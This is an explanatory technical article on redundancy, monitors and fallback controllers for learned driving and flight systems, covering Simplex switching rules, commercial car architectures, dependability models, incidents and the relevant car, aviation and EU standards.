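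A stuck switch can go unnoticed for a long time because the system rarely uses it. If switches stick at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and technicians test and repair them every 1,000 hours, a switch will be stuck about 0.5 percent of the time on average. Testing before every one-hour drive reduces this to 0.0005 percent. Designers can also make the switch select the backup if it loses power, which makes missed takeovers rarer but false ones more common.

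A faulty primary can mislead the decision module by reporting a false position or by signalling that it is healthy. The module therefore needs its own measurements and must check everything it receives. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that each component's regular "heartbeat" signal arrives and that its data are within a reasonable range, though a range check can miss a wrong value that falls within the range.

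Bad data can make the recovery dangerous. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, the recovery system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirements therefore forbid automatic recovery when a part the system depends on has failed.

Shared hardware is another weakness. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network and the safety software exchanged data through two one-way buffers, so the network could not overwrite the measurements it received. But the network and the safety software shared one chip and its power supply. Separate computers with separate power supplies avoid this weakness but add size and weight.

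### Automatic and human switching

Shuttle crews switched to the backup by hand and generally had about ten seconds to do so. A car often has much less time. If a person had to make the switch in the braking example and took 1.5 seconds, the car would need 83.4 metres.

The person may also be unable to respond. In the 2016 F-16 incident, the cockpit gave automatic warnings and the instructor radioed three times, but the student pilot was unconscious. The automatic recovery began at about the time of the third call.

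People can still help when they have information that the automatic rule doesn't use. F-16 pilots can start a recovery themselves or interrupt one. A person can also decide when to return control to the primary controller, which is usually less urgent than the takeover. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, an operator had to acknowledge a safety stop before the neural network could drive again.

### Returning control to the primary

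Some systems, which Hobbs and colleagues call *unlatched*, return control to the primary as soon as the condition that caused the takeover ends. A *latched* system leaves the backup in control until it meets a separate release condition. In the original Simplex design, the primary stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it.

Phan and colleagues developed the Neural Simplex Architecture to return control automatically and make the primary controller, a neural network, less likely to repeat its mistake. They propose two rules for returning control, which they call *reverse switching*. The system can simulate the neural network controlling the vehicle for several steps and return control if no takeover would occur, or it can wait until the vehicle is far enough from the takeover boundary.

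A simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres a second used the distance rule. At that speed, the backup took over if the network's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which guaranteed at least four control cycles, or 0.4 seconds, without another takeover. Returning control to the network doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the backup can still take over whenever necessary.

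Both rules check only where the vehicle is or will be. After a hardware fault, the vehicle may be far from any obstacle while the computer is still broken, so the release condition must also require the computer to pass a test. Replicas in a redundant set must also return to the same state before they can vote again.

#### Retraining after a takeover

While the backup is in control, the neural network keeps proposing actions that the vehicle does not carry out. A simulation predicts where each action would have led. In the rover experiment, the training program gave −20,000 points to an action that would have caused a takeover and 10,000 to one that reached the target. Other actions received a penalty that grew with the distance to the target. The training never used the backup's actions, because the network might have learned to imitate the less capable controller.

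A pole-balancing experiment by Phan and colleagues supports using dangerous actions as training examples. When the training program replaced every such action with a safe one from the backup, the resulting networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained on the dangerous actions with a penalty never proposed one. Both learning methods they tried gave these results.

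The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs and was in control for 70,974 cycles, each of which provided one training update. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs that met the takeover condition fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for another three million samples helped much less.

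They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately undertrained network and a backup that turns off the insulin pump. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing. Phan and colleagues report that the network performs well, but not perfectly, with new arrangements. All the replicas in a redundant set would need the same update, as with any online learning. If that update were bad, the takeover rule would still protect the vehicle, but the backup would be in control more of the time.

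### Repeated switching

Without a strict rule for returning control to the primary, the two controllers may switch back and forth many times. The backup brings the vehicle just inside the boundary, the primary takes it out again, and the backup has to step back in. Two controllers that each steady the vehicle on their own can destabilise it if they alternate too quickly.

Suppose the vehicle's error can triple just after a switch and then shrinks by 10 percent in each cycle. After *t* cycles, it is at most 3 × 0.9ᵗ times its size before the switch. If the controllers switch every five cycles, the error can grow by 77 percent each time and become about 300 times as large after ten switches. If each controller runs for at least 11 cycles, the error shrinks from one switch to the next.

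*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) enforces such a minimum time, called the *dwell time*. If the error can grow by a factor *κ* after a switch and shrinks by a factor *ρ* in each cycle, the dwell time must be longer than

log *κ* / log(1/*ρ*)

cycles. In a Simplex system, this minimum should apply only to the backup. If the primary also had to stay in control for 11 cycles, it might take the vehicle out of the recoverable region before the backup could act.

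A fixed dwell time has to cover the slowest recovery, which took 12.45 seconds for the robot in Jäger and colleagues' 2025 study. On a simulated track with sharp corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 metres a second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. With the backup, the robot stayed within 0.708 metres of the path but averaged only 0.49 metres a second, close to the backup's speed limit of 0.5. Jäger and colleagues attribute part of the lost performance to the long dwell time.

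An alternative is *hysteresis*, which uses a stricter threshold for the return than for the takeover. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a suitable gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches, because the system needs time to cross the gap. Nesti and colleagues' balancing arm switched to the backup when its instability index reached 1 and returned to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the error, the error had to fall to about a third of its value at takeover.

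Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed dwell time with hysteresis in their 2026 system. They tested it on an urban track with a neural network that had learned from recordings of a person driving the robot. Apart from takeovers at the start and end of the route, the backup took over three times in three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres from its path. The new system also used different backup controllers, so these results don't measure the effect of the return rule alone.

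## Designs and rules for cars and aircraft

How much backup a car needs depends on what its driver is expected to do. Engineers describe the driver's role using the levels of automation defined by SAE, a standards organisation. At Level 2 the driver supervises constantly and is the backup. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set limits, such as one city or one type of road, and has to handle its own faults.

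Car companies have published designs with a second channel, meaning a second path from the sensors to the vehicle's commands. Depending on the design, this channel is a replica of the first, a different learned system or a more conventional program.

### Two computers that share the driving

Waymo operates Level 4 robotaxis, and its *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the car's computer to two independent engines. Both halves normally work in parallel as one unit, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. An earlier, undated Waymo description has a secondary computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary has failed. Fox News presented both descriptions together in August 2026, but they describe different levels of backup. The car is fail-operational for the loss of a computer if the remaining half can continue the journey, whereas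 a backup that can only stop the car provides a reduced service.

Waymo does not say in the 2026 description whether the halves run the same networks or compare their outputs. If the halves don't compare outputs, differences from rounding or sampling can't cause a false takeover, but a half that sends wrong commands on time could stay in control.

Tesla's design may compare the outputs of two chips. Cadence, a chip-design software company, reported from a 2019 conference that Tesla's computer had two identical chips with separate power supplies. Tesla's engineers said the chips could run either redundantly or separately, so having two chips does not prove that both ran the same neural networks.

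TeslaMagz, a website about Tesla, reports that the two halves of the newer AI4 computer run the same tasks and continually check each other's results. *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained*, by the car-accessory seller BASENOR, traces the claim to a Tesla post of 20 February 2026. If this second-hand account is right, the halves are replicas and, like any pair, would need a self-test or other evidence to decide which should drive after a mismatch.

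A Tesla patent described by Teslarati covers a way to bring a failed processor back into operation. Circuitry reads the current state of a working processor and loads it into the failed one. The patent isn't proof that Tesla's cars use this method.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

In late 2024, Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving chips and software, presented a different arrangement for decisions with more than two options, where three systems may not produce a majority.

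Mobileye therefore gives the systems different jobs. The *primary* is a complete self-driving system that proposes a path. The *guardian* only checks whether that path is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the path of the *fallback*, a second complete self-driving system. The primary and the fallback can choose different good paths around an obstacle without causing a problem, because the guardian doesn't require them to agree.

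Mobileye also gives a theorem about the error rate. If each system fails with a probability of at most *ε*, independently of the others, the combination fails with a probability proportional to *ε*² at most. One can derive this by taking the failure probability of each system as exactly *ε* and counting the ways to end up with a wrong path:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability *ε*².
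- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong, with probability *ε*²(1 − *ε*).
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it by mistake and the fallback is wrong, with probability *ε*²(1 − *ε*).

The total failure probability is 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³, exactly the same as for three voting replicas. With *ε* = 0.001, the combination fails about three times in a million. But if one in ten of the primary's errors also caused the guardian to err, these shared errors alone would cause 100 failures in a million.

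Mobileye tries to keep its two driving systems from making the same errors by giving them different sensors. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and it combines the two systems in its production design. The second system is therefore a different driving system rather than a replica or a simple non-learned backup. The selection rule doesn't check the fallback's path, so the fallback has to be good enough to drive on its own.

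### BMW's vote on whether the car is safe

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the driver may look away. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) outlines its architecture. A "comfort channel" combines the data from all the sensors and normally drives the car. The system also calculates a separate set of safety constraints from each type of sensor (radar, camera and lidar). If the car violates the constraints from two or more types of sensor, the system switches to a safe fallback path.

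The paper analyses a simplified version in more detail. In each sensor channel, a neural network tracks the objects around the car, and a hand-written check requests emergency braking if an object in the car's lane is too close for the car's speed. The car brakes when at least two channels request it, so a single channel can't prevent braking by missing an object or cause it by detecting one that isn't there.

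Voting works here because each channel outputs only yes or no. The three trackers may report distances of 24.8, 25.0 and 25.3 metres, but the channels disagree only if the threshold lies between those values, and even then two of the three agree. The check and the vote are simple enough to treat as deterministic, although the distances still come from learned models.

#### How much testing the vote saves

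Werling and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that has stopped partly in the lane. The numbers are examples, not BMW's real figures. The situation arises once every 50 hours, and a system that ignored it would cause a severe injury one time in ten. If the designers allow one such injury in a billion hours, the system may fail with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

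per encounter. Demonstrating this by testing the whole car would take about two million encounters without a failure.

Testing the sensor channels separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole car. In one example, three sensors each face 1,000 pedestrians and miss zero, one and two of them, respectively. The researchers add one to each sensor's misses and two to its trials, because a sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials may still miss a pedestrian later. This gives estimated failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that two or more sensors fail together. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole car would take roughly 100,000 successful stops.

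By the same formula, three sensors that each passed about 2,450 encounters without a miss would meet the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is about 1/800 as many encounters as the whole-car test needs, but the reduction depends on the sensors' misses being independent. If fog made two sensors miss the same car only once in 10,000 encounters, the system would fail 200 times as often as the target allows. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for the first calculation, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent failures.

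### A classical stack beside a learned one

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, announced in January 2026, comes closest to a learned controller with a non-learned backup. NVIDIA says an end-to-end AI system handles the core driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into a driving path without separately programmed steps in between. According to NVIDIA, the classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

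The "classical" stack may still contain trained parts. Conventional driving software often uses neural networks to recognise objects and hand-written rules to plan around them. If this stack does the same, it is only partly non-learned. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so the driver remains the final backup.

*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a fallback layer in an older system, where it could replace the path proposed by a learned planner. In simulation, adding the layer reduced collisions by 95 percent, close calls by 40 percent and uncomfortable braking by 92 percent. The most common reasons for using the fallback included paths that left the road surface, paths predicted to collide with other road users, and steering that changed too abruptly.

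The layer also made the car drive too passively 29.5 percent more often. This is a drawback of a cautious backup, and whether it is acceptable depends on how often the car holds up traffic or leads other drivers to cut in.

The table compares the five car designs.

| Design | Normally drives | Checks | Takes over | Second channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2026 | Two halves working as one unit | Fault detection | The remaining half | Possibly a replica |
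| Tesla AI4, 2026 | Two halves running the same tasks | Each half checks the other | The remaining half | A replica, by second-hand accounts |
| Mobileye, 2024 | Primary | Guardian | Fallback | A different self-driving system |
| BMW, 2025 | Comfort channel | Three sensor channels, by vote | Safe fallback path | Different learned trackers with hand-written checks |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | End-to-end AI | Classical stack | Classical stack | Conventional software, perhaps with learned parts |

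### Comparing the architectures

Companies rarely publish enough to compare their products, so researchers compare general architectures. The Autonomous is an industry group started in 2019 by TTTech Auto, a supplier of safety software. Its working group on safety and architecture published a report in late 2023, which Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) summarises. The working group sorted architectures into monolithic ones with a single channel, symmetric ones whose channels do the same job, and asymmetric ones whose channels do different jobs. It judged them on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended behaviour.

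The most suitable architectures shared a pattern called *Doer/Checker/Fallback*. The doer drives, the checker evaluates the doer's plan, and the fallback takes over if the plan fails the check. Mobileye's scheme has the same three roles. In TTTech Auto's *We need to have redundancy*, vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman explains that comparing two channels fails for many driving functions because they have no single right answer, whereas a checker only needs criteria for an acceptable plan.

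#### Four designs in one model

The working group's assessment was qualitative. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, put numbers on four of its reference designs. Two of the five researchers work for TTTech Auto. They modelled a Level 4 system for motorways in these versions:

- *Triple modular redundancy* has three complete driving channels with different software. Two simple voters look for a majority whose outputs are similar enough.
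- *Channel-wise Doer/Checker/Fallback* has one monitor that checks both the main driving system and the fallback.
- *Layer-wise Doer/Checker/Fallback* gives the main system and the fallback a checker each.
- *AD-EYE* has a supervisor that sets limits on what the main channel may do, and a fallback that nothing checks.

Each complex part failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each voter or selector at 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the standard case, 12.5 percent of the complex parts' failures had a common cause, and 30 percent made a part send wrong outputs instead of no output. If no usable command remained, the car carried out a stored emergency stop, which succeeded 85 percent of the time.

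For the voting design, the researchers also included cases where healthy channels disagree so much that no majority exists. They tried rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ an hour for these cases, and the choice of rate moved the voting design from one end of the ranking to the other.

| Architecture | Safety over 35,000 hours | Ability to keep driving |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Doer/Checker/Fallback | Highest | Next after voting with rare or medium disagreement |
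| Channel-wise Doer/Checker/Fallback | Second over longer periods | Low |
| Voting, rare disagreement | Close to the channel-wise design, but falls behind it | Among the highest |
| AD-EYE | Lower | Intermediate |
| Voting, medium disagreement | Lower | Among the highest |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Lowest |

A rough calculation shows why frequent disagreement is so harmful. If such disagreements occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, a car has a 39 percent chance of at least one in 5,000 hours. Each one triggers an emergency stop that fails 15 percent of the time, so about 6 percent of cars would reach an unsafe state without any broken part. At 10⁻⁵ an hour, about 0.7 percent would.

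Even the highest rate that Drago and colleagues tested is low for learned channels. In the earlier example of a controller making 20 decisions a second, one false miscomparison per million decisions was 0.072 an hour, 720 times that rate. The comparison is loose because a miscomparison in a set of three often still leaves a majority. But a designer who wants the reliability in the table's better voting rows must first show that healthy channels almost never leave the voter without a majority.

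*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a similar weakness in an architecture that compares different perception systems. The perception systems differ in many ways that don't affect safety, and any of these differences can make the car switch to its fallback and stop.

#### When a longer life is worse

Of the two Doer/Checker/Fallback designs, the channel-wise one begins an emergency manoeuvre after any single failure, so it rarely drives with a damaged system. The layer-wise one can keep driving after some failures. The layer-wise design was the safest over the period studied, but when every car was followed until it stopped working, it was more likely than the channel-wise design to end in an unsafe state.

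In AD-EYE, increasing the share of failures that produced wrong outputs lengthened the average time before the system stopped working. Part of this gain was only apparent, because nothing checked the fallback. The car continued when its fallback had a hidden error, though it would have stopped if the fallback had produced no output.

The researchers used estimated failure rates agreed with the working group, gave equivalent parts the same rate in every design, and left out repairs. The ranking is therefore better evidence about the logic of the designs than about any car on the road. The three voting channels ran different software, so the model doesn't cover identical copies of one network, which would share far more than 12.5 percent of their failures.

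### When stopping is the backup

When a vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its journey, most of these designs bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a standstill. The movement that gets it there is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. Waymo's safety report (2020) lists the minimal risk condition as the fallback.

In *Deriving Architectural Requirements for SAE J3016 Level 3 System*, Mudunuri and Jayakumar start from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and conclude that a Level 3 car has to be fail-operational. After a serious failure, enough of the car must still work for it to keep driving until it reaches a safe state or hands over to the driver.

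When no computer can supply a new path, the car can follow a stored path calculated before the failure, as in the model by Drago and colleagues. A car slowing from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, so by the end it is relying on information that is ten seconds old. If another vehicle pulls into that space, the stored path can't change. Drago and colleagues varied the success rate of the emergency stop from 75 to 95 percent. The change mattered most for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which rely most heavily on the stored stop.

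#### A car that should have stayed still

A car can also choose the wrong manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it clears the lane, but here it was dangerous because a person was under the car, which the system did not recognise.

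A redundant computer running the same software would probably have made the same choice. A backup that could only brake and hold would have kept the car still, but it would also leave cars in live traffic when pulling over after a collision is safer.

#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets, some blocking junctions, and the company suspended its service.

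The company explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer, which added to the congestion.

Waiting for confirmation is cautious and does little harm when one car does it, but many cars waiting at once can block streets that emergency vehicles need. The stoppage resembles a common-cause failure, since one event put the whole fleet into the same state and overloaded the service that every car relied on. Adding computers to each car would not have helped, because the onboard computers had not failed. The company could reduce the risk by letting cars decide more often without confirmation or by providing more remote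 workers, but skipping confirmation removes a check that may sometimes prevent an accident.

### Learned controllers in flight

Researchers have flown learned controllers mainly on test aircraft that carry a pilot and a conventional control system. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning in flight. The network adjusted the research controller's commands when the aircraft stopped responding as expected, and the pilot could switch back to conventional control.

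In one set of tests, the engineers simulated a failure by holding one of the horizontal tail surfaces still. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's adjustments. NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but that pilots also encountered a tendency towards roll oscillations, in which their own corrections help keep the aircraft rocking from side to side. A monitor that checked only for hardware faults would not have detected this problem, because the network had not broken down.

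The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test new control software. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the aircraft made 21 flights with machine-learned controllers between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

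The X-62A can return to its ordinary flight controls if the experimental software exceeds set limits or the safety pilot switches it off. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if no pilot had needed the switch on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of needing it could be as high as 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. The pilots' record also excludes any automatic returns to the ordinary controls.

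### Redundancy in the car standards

ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, assigns each hazard an integrity level from A to D. Stricter levels require more thorough development and testing. The standard covers design faults and random hardware failures. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* describes a lockstep processor (a self-checking pair of cores on one chip) as one way to meet the standard's hardware requirements.

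The standard lets designers share a strict requirement between redundant channels and develop each one to a lower level. But Werling and colleagues point out that each channel must then satisfy the original requirement by itself. A neural network that sometimes misses a vehicle can't do that, even if three of them together are safe enough. The simplified BMW design therefore develops each channel to the original level, even though it has three.

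Werling and colleagues think the more basic problem is the standard's assumption that developers will correct every error they find. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. Enough testing will always find a case in which a perception system fails, and improving the system makes such cases rarer without eliminating them. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, allows for such failures. It suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole car among its parts, but the researchers find it vague about how to do this.

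ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and shifts much of the focus from the program to its training data and tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that each learned part already has a maximum allowed failure rate. It also recommends the same methods at every integrity level, whereas ISO 26262 demands more at the stricter levels. Their paper proposes BMW's rival framework, so its criticisms are partly an argument for that framework.

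### Rules for aircraft and the EU AI Act

The ASTM standard F3269 applies the Simplex principle to aircraft, under the name *run-time assurance*. The monitor can supervise a learned controller, and the standard doesn't require several copies of that controller to agree.

The March 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It applies only to models that finish learning before approval, which would exclude a network like the F-15's. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

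Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but does not prescribe a number of channels or a type of backup. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

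These dates matter less for cars and aircraft than for other products because Article 2 exempts AI systems that fall under the EU's vehicle approval and aviation safety laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Commission must instead take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing disagreement between healthy learned replicas, because it mentions inconsistencies within a system. But it doesn't limit how far their outputs may differ or specify what a voter should do when they differ. The car standards, as Werling and colleagues describe them, start from a required behaviour and treat departures from it as malfunctions or insufficiencies. Two replicas that pass an obstacle on different sides may both satisfy the requirement, which leaves the designer to justify the voter's rule.
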